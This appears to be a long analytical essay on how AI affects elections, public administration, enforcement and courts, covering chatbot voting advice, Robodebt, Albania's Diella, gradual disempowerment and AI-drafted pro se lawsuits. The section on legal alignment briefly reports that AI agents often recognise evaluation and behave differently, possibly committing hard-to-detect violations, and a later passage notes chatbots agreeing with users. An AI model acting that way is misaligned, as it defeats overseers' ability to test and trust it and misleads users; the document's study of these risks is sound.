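Users start conversations with general-purpose chatbots, so the chatbots don't have to solicit replies. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 5,273 American adults, in which 8 percent had used a chatbot for information about that year's elections. Of those users, 40 percent, or about 3 percent of all adults, had wanted suggestions about how to vote. Reuters' *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* quotes a much higher estimate, in which 25 percent of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. Pew's figure is safer to use because Pew describes its survey.

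How readily a chatbot recommends a candidate depends heavily on the conversation. Yale researchers studied about 2,500 regular users before the midterms, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. Once users had explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 percent of conversations and Claude in 40 percent. But when Princeton researchers sent fixed questions through users' accounts, ChatGPT named one candidate as the better match in only 2 of 576 answers before the election. Each Princeton question mentioned one priority, such as the cost of childcare, while the Yale users could discuss several issues at length.

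The Princeton team repeated the audit a week after the election. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, mostly a Democrat. Before the election, 78 percent of its answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, an election information service, but none did afterwards. The answers leaned slightly towards each user's own party, which would tend to reinforce existing views more than change them.

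No one has shown that an AI company deliberately slanted these answers to help a candidate, but simple arithmetic gives a rough range for the possible effect. If 8 percent of voters consulted chatbots that all favoured the same candidate, and this moved their votes by 3 points, the overall result would shift by about a quarter of a point. With 25 percent of voters and a 10-point effect, it would shift by 2.5 points, enough to decide many close races. Opposing campaigns might not notice in time to respond, because the conversations are private.

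Candidates are already trying to influence chatbots' answers. Reuters reports that a consultant, in a proposal for Mike Minogue, who was running for governor of Massachusetts, recommended publishing hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots to find and paying for placements on websites they often cite. In less prominent races, candidates may first need to get chatbots to recognise that the election exists. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transport board who created profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia because chatbots seemed to have no information about the race.

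## Public administration carried out by AI

A party that wins an election, or a campaign that wins a ballot measure, still needs officials to put its policy into practice. That can take longer than passing the law.

Suppose a parliament creates a rent subsidy for low-paid workers. The ministry needs a budget, staff and software before it can pay anyone. Its lawyers have to settle questions the law left open, such as whether a lodger counts as a tenant. Managers then train several hundred caseworkers. When the guidance doesn't cover a situation, caseworkers in different towns handle it differently until somebody appeals.

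Most of this is work time, but officials can also add agreement time, even without a formal veto. A ministry that dislikes the subsidy can ask for another legal opinion or assign its weakest staff to the project. Individual officials can object in writing, resign, or tell an auditor or a journalist that an order is unlawful.

Refusing an order can matter even if someone else carries it out. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the president. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening, so the refusals delayed Nixon by only a few hours. But the public learned from them that senior lawyers thought the order improper, and within two weeks Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.

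| Source of delay | Kind of time | Effect of automating the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training | Work | Mostly disappears once the system works |
| Interpreting the rule | Work and agreement | One central reading replaces many local ones, so a mistake affects every case |
| Deliberate slowness | Agreement | Disappears from the automated steps |
| Objections and resignations | Agreement | Fewer officials can object, and the work continues if they leave |
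| Disclosure of wrongdoing | Agreement | Fewer people see what the agency is doing, though its records may be more complete |

Automation also adds its own delay, because someone has to specify the system, test it and connect it to old databases. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) reports that a British minister called AI a £45 billion "jackpot" for the public sector. Matt Clifford, who advised the government on AI, had already warned that there were no convenient gaps for AI to fill, and that officials would have to rebuild parts of the state to get the savings.

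### Advice and decisions

An AI system advises if an official must act before its output takes effect, and decides if its output takes effect unless someone intervenes. If fifty caseworkers can each check ten files a day, their office completes 500 files a day, however quickly software writes the recommendations. Software that decides could complete 50,000 a day, but no caseworker would have the chance to refuse one.

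AI can weaken officials' influence over ministers even if it only gives advice. A former senior civil servant told Dunn that British ministers in the 1990s were "prisoners of their officials", who had a monopoly on advice. A data team set up in Downing Street in 2020 changed this, because it could use its figures to disprove a department's claims in front of the prime minister. In the spending review of June 2025, the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money. When a minister can get a second opinion in minutes, officials find it harder to put the minister off a policy by saying it is impossible. This shortens the time it takes to reach agreement, although the officials' objections will sometimes have been right.

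In 2025, a DOGE engineer wrote a program that used a language model to pick out contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica found that it read only the first few pages of each contract and marked more than 2,000 for cancellation. It listed some contracts as worth $34 million when they were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer said nobody should act on the results without checking them. The program only gave advice, so its errors did harm only if the staff reviewing its list missed them.

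Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began a more careful trial in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help judge whether Medicare should cover certain treatments, but only a licensed clinician can refuse coverage. This requires human judgment where a mistake would hurt the patient most. However, the clinicians work for the companies, which earn a share of the money they save and so gain from refusals.

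The public can benefit substantially. The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions, reported that the average wait on its national phone line fell from about half an hour in January 2025 to under ten minutes that autumn. The agency had expanded automated answering, but it had also moved office staff onto the phones, so AI's share of the improvement is unclear. The average also excludes time spent waiting for a callback.

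The United Arab Emirates, which also has an AI office for legislation, plans to go further. In January 2025 Abu Dhabi, its largest emirate, announced a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to automate all government processes by 2027. That October it introduced an AI agent that can renew licences and pay recurring bills for people who use its public services app. The federal government also announced that an AI system would be a non-voting adviser to the cabinet from January 2026. These are plans and launches, so they don't show how much time the systems save. But almost all the time it takes to renew a licence is work time, and few officials would refuse to renew one for reasons of conscience.

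### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a chatbot called Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence. It was to take part in public procurement, through which the government chooses its suppliers. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible" (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

Diella was already an assistant on the government's online portal. It has handled more than three million interactions and 160,000 documents since January 2025, according to government figures in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The work on procurement has gone much more slowly. A year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its managers had only just drafted the technical specifications, according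 to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

In November 2026 Rama presented a new purchasing system in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, and said that anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand. He acknowledged in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that this was a change from the original idea. Fourteen months after the appointment, the planned role for AI looked closer to giving advice than to making the decisions he had first described.

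Prosecutors have accused managers of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group, allegedly in return for bribes. A court put senior officials there under house arrest in December 2025. No one had been convicted by September 2026, and the suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, according to *OCCRP*, 24 Orë's summary of work by a network of investigative journalists. El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella to commit the alleged offences.

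The plan is still open to corruption because a company that can't bribe the software can bribe the person who writes its criteria or chooses its data. Bribing one manager might be enough with a single automated system, whereas a briber may have to win over most of the officials when several judge each bid. The government also never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

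### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple formula rather than AI. From 2016, the welfare agency's computers divided each benefit recipient's annual income in tax records by 26, treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, and compared it with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The agency averaged her A$13,000 over the whole year, which gave her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including the thirteen fortnights when she truthfully reported earning nothing. It then demanded some of her benefits back unless she could prove what she had earned.

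Compliance officers had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, sometimes by asking employers for payslips. The automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone. In early 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned the head of her department that the scheme was wrongly taking money from people. That March a tribunal ruled that one such debt had no legal basis, but the department neither appealed nor stopped the scheme.

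The government did not stop relying on averaging until November 2019. In 2021 a federal judge found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Besides refunds, it paid A$112 million in a first settlement and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. The scheme reached full scale within months, but it ran for three years, and the legal claims over it took almost six more to settle.

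Under the old procedure, an officer who doubted a debt could decline to raise it. Taylor could only write to her superiors, because the letters could now go out without officers like her.

People made most of the decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, so automation deserves less of the blame. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit claims for risk, with foreign nationality as one of the risk factors. Officials then checked the highest-scoring claims without knowing why the model had selected them. If parents could not show that they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs, officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros.

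The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, had written in a memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored the memo, and it became public only in 2020. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged. By 2025, when Palmen was the minister in charge of the compensation, the government had recognised more than 40,000 such parents and was still processing claims.

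Taylor and Palmen were right, but their superiors overruled or ignored them, so both cases count against relying too heavily on officials' objections. Their warnings still became evidence for the later inquiries. An agency without such staff might have had no written warning for investigators to find.

### A state that needs fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they cannot function without them. Citizens have explicit influence through voting, and implicit influence because the state needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials and so cannot treat them too badly. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, this implicit influence is informal power that citizens hold without having to organise.

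On this argument, AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI companies produced most of the taxable income, a government would have less reason to educate its people or keep them productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite instead of bargaining with taxpayers. Police and soldiers can refuse to act against a crowd that includes their relatives, but a government with autonomous weapons would not need their consent. Officials who interpret the law also soften it in individual cases, which automated systems might not do.

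Elections could continue as governments automate, but politicians would lose less by ignoring voters or taking away their rights. This could happen without anyone planning to seize power, because governments have ordinary reasons to automate. Software is cheaper than staff, rival states are adopting it, and it doesn't build up an independent power base as a police chief might.

Most of the argument rests on historical analogy, and the oil states are an imperfect one. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and run the state, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a government doesn't need them for any of this.

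As AI replaces officials, the protection they provide by refusing unlawful orders would probably weaken slowly at first. If an order needs the cooperation of 1,000 officials, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of publicly refusing, at least one will almost certainly refuse. With 100 officials the chance is still 63 percent, but with ten it is under 10 percent. Real officials influence one another, so the actual chances would differ. Still, an agency could automate most of its work without obvious harm and then lose most of this protection when it automates the rest.

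Officials' refusal can also harm the public. In the American South, registrars helped disenfranchise black citizens by deciding which of them had passed a literacy test. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended such tests in much of the region and let the federal government send its own examiners. Software that marked every test the same way would have removed one of the registrars' methods, but the test would still have penalised people whom the state had refused to educate properly.

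Consistent treatment is a real advantage of automation, as is a shorter wait for someone who needs benefit payments to cover the rent. The case for automation is strongest where an official's conscience rarely matters and mistakes are easy to reverse, as with licence renewals. It is much weaker for debt collection, detention or deportation, where an official's refusal to act may prevent serious harm and a wrong decision can take years to undo.

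### Near-complete enforcement

Agencies now detect only some offences. Suppose a minor offence carries a $100 fine and inspectors detect one offence in fifty. Each offence then costs the offender $2 on average. If AI detected every offence, the average would rise to $100 without any change in the law.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that such "perfect enforcement" would give great legal power to whoever controls the AI agents. A company that supplied them could direct them to enforce some laws and overlook others for commercial reasons. An authoritarian government could use them against its critics. Many agencies and courts might also rely on the same few underlying models, so the same bias could affect bodies that are supposed to check one another.

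Kolt also worries that perfect enforcement would obstruct reform, because people who challenge a law might face penalties before a court or legislature could hear them. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the city's segregated buses for more than a year, relying partly on car pools they organised. Police harassed the drivers with traffic tickets, and the city eventually asked a court to stop the car pools. The court did so on 13 November 1956, the same day the Supreme Court confirmed that bus segregation was unconstitutional. If the city had been able to penalise every driver from the first week, it might have ended the boycott many months earlier.

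Strict enforcement can also speed up reform. Ulysses Grant argued in his 1869 inaugural address that nothing gets a bad law repealed as effectively as enforcing it strictly. Robodebt gives this some support, since sending letters to hundreds of thousands of people soon attracted lawyers and journalists, though the scheme still lasted three years. Grant's argument assumes that the law is enforced against influential people. If whoever controls the software can exempt them, the remaining offenders may have too little influence to get the law changed.

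Kolt presents perfect enforcement as a possibility and gives no date for it. Perfect enforcement would be easiest for rules that cameras or payment records can check, such as speed limits and tax filing. It would be much harder for vague duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, because people disagree about what counts as a breach.

### Building systems that refuse

If AI replaces officials who could refuse unlawful orders, one answer is to build AI systems that refuse them too. Kolt calls research on this "legal alignment". In some tests, simply telling an AI agent to follow the relevant law makes it comply more often. A stronger version would draw on the legal philosopher Hart, who argued that people in a working legal system accept its rules as standards and don't merely fear punishment. An agent built this way would obey the law even when nobody was checking.

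Such a system might refuse more reliably than people do. Officials have salaries and pensions to lose, which is one reason many carry out orders they think are wrong. If the Australian agency's software had rejected any debt without a legal basis, it could have stopped Robodebt before the first letter went out.

But it would have helped much less in the Netherlands, where the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years. A system that followed the law as the courts then read it would have applied the rule too. Palmen objected on grounds of fairness as well as legality. Designers could also tell a system to refuse unfair orders, but then they, rather than the elected government, would decide what counts as unfair.

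Testing is also difficult because, as Kolt notes, AI agents often recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave differently. A very capable agent might avoid obvious violations but commit others that are hard to detect. The government or company in control could also change the system's instructions, or replace it with one that never refuses. A minister can dismiss an official too, but a dismissed official can still speak to a journalist or testify in court.

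Human officials also decide separately whether to refuse an order. A thousand copies of one model would probably reach nearly the same judgement, so they would block an unlawful order completely or not at all. A mistaken refusal could stop pension payments across a country. Whoever wrote the rules for refusing would have something like a veto over government action, and today that is usually the AI company. Kolt points out that obeying the law is not among the absolute limits in the document Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models. However, the company's chief executive has said that governments could in principle require every such document to begin with a common section that overrides the rest.

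## Litigation and court capacity

If no official or AI system refuses an unlawful order, the people harmed by the order can still ask a court to stop it. Lawsuits also change rules that everyone had thought lawful. The most lasting change comes from precedent. When an appeal court decides what a law means, the courts below it have to apply that reading in later cases. A judge can also suspend a rule, sometimes within weeks, while a case continues. Companies sue governments too, as Anthropic did with the US Defense Department.

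A lawsuit can succeed without a ruling because defending a rule costs money. A small town facing a $300,000 legal bill to defend a parking ordinance may repeal the ordinance even if it would probably have won the case.

Before suing, a person has to realise that they have a legal claim. The plaintiff then chooses a court, writes a complaint setting out the facts and the law, and pays a fee, which is $405 in federal court. The defendant often asks the judge to dismiss the case. If the case goes ahead, the two sides exchange evidence and argue over it. Most cases settle before trial. AI can do much of the research, writing and reading for both sides, but somebody at the court still has to read what they file. Time spent waiting for a busy judge counts as work time, but the work is the court's, and the litigants can't do it themselves.

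Lower drafting costs also make it easier to try the same argument in many courts. If opponents of a federal rule find plaintiffs in ten districts, and each judge has an independent 10 percent chance of suspending the rule, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 percent. A single success achieves less than it used to, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court restricted judges' power to suspend a federal policy for people who had not sued.

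### The rise in self-representation

Most people who sue in federal court hire a lawyer, and the number who don't hardly changed for years. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding prisoners' petitions and organised mass litigation. About 11 percent involved a pro se litigant, meaning someone without a lawyer. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the share reached 16.8 percent.

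| Fiscal year | Pro se cases | Share of cases | Sampled complaints with AI text (calendar year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | not available | not available | 18.0% |

The increase in pro se litigation came from plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 39,167 cases in fiscal 2025, about twice their earlier average, while the number of defendants without a lawyer fell slightly. The number of cases in which both sides had lawyers did not decline. In all but six states, pro se filings in fiscal 2025 exceeded those in any year before ChatGPT's release.

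Courts record every filing, order and hearing in a case as a docket entry. Pro se cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 produced 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than those filed before ChatGPT's release. Entries per pro se case rose by 38 percent, so most of the increase came from a rise in the number of cases. Cases with lawyers also produced 23 percent more entries each. The share of pro se cases that finished within 180 days stayed within its normal range.

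To look for AI directly, Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 36 of the 200 (18 percent) from early 2026. With a sample that small, the true share in 2026 could be anywhere from about 13 to 24 percent. The sample also includes lawyers' complaints, and over-represents them, so the share of pro se plaintiffs who use AI may be much higher than 18 percent. Law360 Pulse's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts* estimates that AI was used in 72 percent of self-represented complaints and 34 percent of lawyers' complaints in one Californian county in 2026, but notes that detectors can disagree widely.

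### AI or economic hardship?

These figures can't prove that AI caused the increase. ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, so Shah and Levy could compare only with earlier years, not with similar courts that didn't have it. Finding AI text in a complaint shows that someone used AI, but that person might have sued anyway. Shah and Levy say they do not claim to have identified a causal effect.

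The increase was concentrated in types of cases where many people already represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and was nearly absent from patent and product liability cases. Shah and Levy think this suggests that AI helps most where writing the complaint is most of the work. But if lawyers had become harder to afford, the increase would probably also have been largest where many people already went without one.

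*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners' petitions as a comparison group because prisoners can rarely use a chatbot. Across 89 federal districts, the pro se share of other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to that of prisoners' petitions between fiscal 2022 and 2025. Adjusting for a trend that had started earlier reduces this to 5.7 points. The comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for both groups in the same district, such as the way clerks record cases.

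Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group, though. They already filed about 90 percent of their petitions without a lawyer, so that share had little room to rise. Rising household debt would also mostly affect people outside prison, so the comparison cannot rule it out as a cause.

Household debt is the main alternative explanation for the rise in pro se filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* reports that American households owed $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025 and that more low-income borrowers were falling behind on payments. People in debt get sued and can't afford lawyers. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts notes that pro se filings also rose during the Great Recession, by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013.

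The evidence fits this explanation poorly. People sued over a debt are defendants, but the number of self-represented defendants fell. Pro se filings have also risen far more since ChatGPT's release than in the increase Tashea cites, and in fiscal 2025 they were 79 percent above their earlier average. Zhang and colleagues found no increase in California's small claims courts, where the claim is a one-page form and lawyers may not appear. Hardship should have brought more people there too, whereas a drafting tool would make little difference.

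Fee waivers offer another way to test whether hardship explains the growth in pro se filings, because plaintiffs who cannot afford the $405 filing fee can ask the court to waive it. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that the share of pro se plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 percent before ChatGPT to 35.9 percent afterwards. Applied to his filing counts, these rates mean that cases with a waiver rose by about 31 percent and cases without one by about 72 percent. More poor people sued, so hardship may have played some role, but most of the growth came from people who could pay the fee.

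Georgetown Law's second explanation, that the federal government cut back its own enforcement in 2025, is harder to dismiss. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or weakened 42 cases that year, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost 70 percent of its lawyers. People whom the government would once have represented may have had to sue for themselves, and civil rights is one of the areas where pro se filings grew most. The pro se share had already risen by three points in fiscal 2024, before these cuts. But in Zhang and colleagues' comparison with prisoners, most of the increase came in fiscal 2025, which fits weaker enforcement about as well as the spread of AI.

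I think AI probably caused a substantial part of the increase, because no other explanation accounts for the timing, the plaintiffs and the AI text together. None of the three studies can establish how large that part is.

### How the new cases end

Pro se plaintiffs lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy found little change in how pro se cases ended within 180 days after ChatGPT's release. Judges dismissed 63 percent of them, compared with 60 percent before. The share that settled rose from 20 to 23 percent, and outright wins stayed below 1 percent. But because there were many more cases, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. More people are therefore getting something by going to court, even if each plaintiff's chances have hardly improved.

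To compare complaints that seemed AI-written with others, Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 pro se complaints on features typical of AI text: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and words that chatbots overuse. He set the threshold for flagging a complaint using complaints from before ChatGPT, some of which also scored highly. Among complaints written without a court form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points.

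The flagged complaints looked more professional, with 37 percent more legal citations per thousand words than the others. But judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and 48 percent ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39 percent of the others. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots are better at citing law than at setting out the facts that make a claim plausible. Easier drafting may also let people file weaker cases, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may encourage them to do so.

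Part of this gap may come from how he measured it. He could study only finished cases, and flagged complaints were more common in the later years. The recent cases that have already finished are mostly quick ones, which often end in dismissal. His data also provide very little evidence about how often plaintiffs win, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment for either side, and plaintiffs won about three of them.

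The two studies of outcomes are compatible. If about 14 percent of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by only about one point, which would be hard to notice in Shah and Levy's totals.

Individual cases vary widely. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before using AI to sue four universities for racial discrimination, and has partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. A defence lawyer in Ohio described a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thought AI had drafted. The court dismissed her case, although he believed a lawyer could have won her some money.

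A case that ends before the defendant answers is unlikely to produce an important precedent. The new cases may therefore affect institutions mostly by burdening courts and defendants.

### Immigration suits in Vermont

In the federal district of Vermont, pro se cases, which people file without a lawyer, rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new ones were against the head of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides applications for green cards and citizenship. The plaintiffs, some of whom had waited two years or more, asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a duty. The writ would require USCIS to decide an application, but not to approve it.

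The applicants chose Vermont because its small court worked quickly and the rules let them sue there. Shah and Levy report that online groups began sharing instructions in 2023, including advice on drafting the papers with AI. One guide on Reddit, for example, recommended Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot, followed by a $150 review from a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr. That guide dates from December 2024, after most of the increase, so it didn't start the trend.

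People originally filed these lawsuits because immigration decisions were slow, not because of AI. In February 2023 federal courts received 943 immigration suits, then a monthly record, and TRAC's *Immigration Processing Delays Prompt Record Number of Mandamus Lawsuits in Federal Court* (2023) attributes the growth mainly to mandamus claims over slow decisions. AI probably made it practical for more people to sue without a full-time lawyer. Vermont accounts for little of the national trend, since the pro se share in fiscal 2024 would have been only about half a percentage point lower without it.

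The Vermont suits show that inexpensive lawsuits can shorten one person's wait without making the institution faster. If USCIS decides an application early to end a lawsuit and has no additional staff, someone who did not sue waits longer. Once enough applicants sue, everyone else has to sue too to avoid a longer wait.

### A queue with little spare capacity

Vermont's court attracted applicants because it was fast, but each new case uses up some of the spare capacity that makes a court fast. A simple model from queueing theory shows how quickly delays can grow. If a court can close a certain number of cases a month, and fewer than that arrive, the average time from filing to closing, in months, is:

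average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose a court can close 100 cases a month. If 90 new cases are filed each month, the average case takes about three days. If 95 are filed, it takes about six. Filings have risen by less than 6 percent, but the average time has doubled because the court's spare capacity has fallen from ten cases a month to five. At 99 filings a month, the average case takes a month, and at 100 or more the backlog keeps growing.

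The model assumes that cases arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that each takes a random amount of time, and that one judge handles them in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody gives up or settles while waiting, that the judge never works faster under pressure, and that the queue has stabilized at its new average. Real courts break all of these assumptions. They have several judges, put criminal and urgent cases first, and close many cases because the parties settle. The figures of three and six days are therefore not estimates for any real court.

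In the model, delays could stay small for years and then grow quickly, so Shah and Levy's finding that pro se cases take as long as before is only mildly reassuring. Courts may have had spare capacity, or judges may be giving each case less attention. Courts may also be keeping up with pro se cases by making other litigants wait.

Courts' workload is growing. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes a Minnesota man whose handwritten lawsuit over his divorce failed within a month. He sued again with help from ChatGPT and Claude and submitted 50 additional filings. Court staff had to read and record each one before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts".

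If court delays lengthen, AI may not be the main reason. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Detention Cases Weigh on Courts, Months After Spike* (2026) reports that urgent petitions from detained immigrants are already delaying civil cases and forcing courts to hire more staff.

### Who gains from congestion

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter explained why some parties do better in court even when the judge is fair. He distinguished people who rarely go to court, such as a divorcing spouse or an injured worker, from organisations that regularly fight similar cases, such as insurers, landlords and government agencies. The organisations know the procedure, employ specialists and can spread their risk over many cases. They can also use litigation to shape the law. An insurer with 1,000 similar claims can settle the 20 most likely to set a bad precedent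 and take a favourable case to appeal, while an injured worker with only one claim has to focus on the compensation.

Galanter thought that overloaded courts increased this advantage. Delay reduces the value of what a plaintiff eventually wins and raises the cost of continuing, which helps whoever already holds the disputed money. Busy judges also encourage settlements and adopt stricter rules to discourage lawsuits. Courts then fully decide fewer cases, and existing rules face fewer challenges. If this is right, AI could lead to many more lawsuits and still slow down legal change through the courts.

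AI weakens some of the organisations' advantages. A chatbot can explain procedure to someone who has never been to court, and plaintiffs without a lawyer (pro se plaintiffs) can impose costs on experienced defendants. An employer that has to spend $20,000 to defeat a hopeless claim may pay $5,000 to settle it. One employers' law firm counted a 49 percent rise in pro se employment suits in 2025, according to *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026). Shah and Levy expect federal agencies to struggle too, because the cost of suing them has fallen faster than their cost of responding.

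Organisations can use AI at a much larger scale than individuals can. Georgetown Law cites evidence that companies use it in state-court debt collection, where a few firms bring most of the abusive cases and often win because the defendant never replies. These wins take very little of a judge's time, so court congestion hardly slows collectors down. AI could help defendants by writing a reply that forces the collector to prove the debt. Federal figures show no increase in self-represented defendants, but most debt cases are in state courts, which these figures don't cover, so AI may be helping defendants there.

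When someone challenges a government rule in court, delay usually favours the rule's supporters, because the rule stays in force. But if a judge suspends the rule at the start, its opponents can get years of relief before a court decides whether they were right. Congestion therefore makes early, temporary orders more important, although judges study a case much less before issuing them than before a final ruling.

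### AI judges and arbitrators

Only Congress can create new permanent federal judgeships, and it has added few since 1990. Courts could instead use AI to help existing judges handle more cases. Suppose a judge spends ten hours on a typical case, six of them reading and drafting. If AI halves those six hours, the case takes seven hours and the judge can handle 43 percent more cases. In the queue above, the court could then absorb the five extra cases a month. The gain disappears if the judge spends the three saved hours checking the AI's work.

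Shah and Levy say that guidance from the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, prohibits judges from using AI to draft opinions. They suggest relaxing that prohibition, sending more simple cases to magistrate judges, or creating a new lower court that would decide the simplest cases mostly with AI. Magistrate judges, who are junior federal judges without lifetime appointments, can give final judgment in a civil case only if both sides consent. The new court would face a much larger constitutional objection, because the Constitution gives federal judicial power to judges with lifetime tenure. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that help judges apply the law as high-risk, and according to its preamble, the final decision must stay with a human.

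There is little evidence on how well AI can judge cases. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a mock war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, while the defendant's character influenced the judges more than precedent did. That consistency would be useful in routine cases. But the experiment used a single appeal with settled facts, so it did not test how well the model decides whom to believe, which is much of a trial judge's work.

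Longer legal tasks are still difficult for AI. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test on a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, in which the best system met every requirement on only about a quarter of tasks. These were lawyers' tasks, so the result is little evidence of how well AI would do a judge's work. Human supervision is not fully reliable either. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors, and later acknowledged that an intern and a law clerk had used AI to prepare them.

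Arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private person decide their dispute, faces fewer legal obstacles. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only on paper. Both sides must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews its draft before issuing the decision. American courts can overturn an arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or exceeding the powers the parties agreed to. It is less clear whether they would enforce a decision that no human had reviewed. French law requires the arbitrator in domestic cases to be a human being.

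Courts can also reduce weak cases by making them riskier to bring. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* reports that Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for employment disputes, ordered a man to pay A$1,230 after he relied on AI-generated arguments for a claim he should have known would fail. In Australia's higher courts, losing parties often have to pay the winner's legal costs. But such penalties also frighten people with good claims and little money.

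AI arbitration would do the least for legal change. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private and set no binding precedent, so a thousand tenants could win the same argument without changing the law for the next one. In consumer and employment contracts, the company normally writes the clause that names the arbitration service. If that service uses AI, a company with thousands of cases can learn which arguments the system accepts, an advantage that a customer with only one case doesn't have.

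## Changing the effect of the law without amending it

A tenant whose lease sends every dispute to private arbitration has the same rights on paper as before, but she can't use them to win a public ruling. The law's effect on her has changed although nobody amended it. The political scientist Jacob Hacker uses the term "drift" for a slower version, in which a rule stays the same while conditions around it change. The US federal minimum wage, for example, reached $7.25 an hour in July 2009. Fifteen years later Congress had not changed it, but prices had risen about 46 percent, so the wage bought about a third less.

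AI could change the effect of laws in several ways. People can use it to find gaps where a law's wording fails to do what legislators intended. Companies can make a new practice so common that legislators later accept it. Offices that hand their work to AI can lose the habits and expertise that made a rule effective. None of these changes needs a vote to begin, so the time it takes to reach agreement delays them much less than it delays a new law.

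### Unrecorded defects in German law

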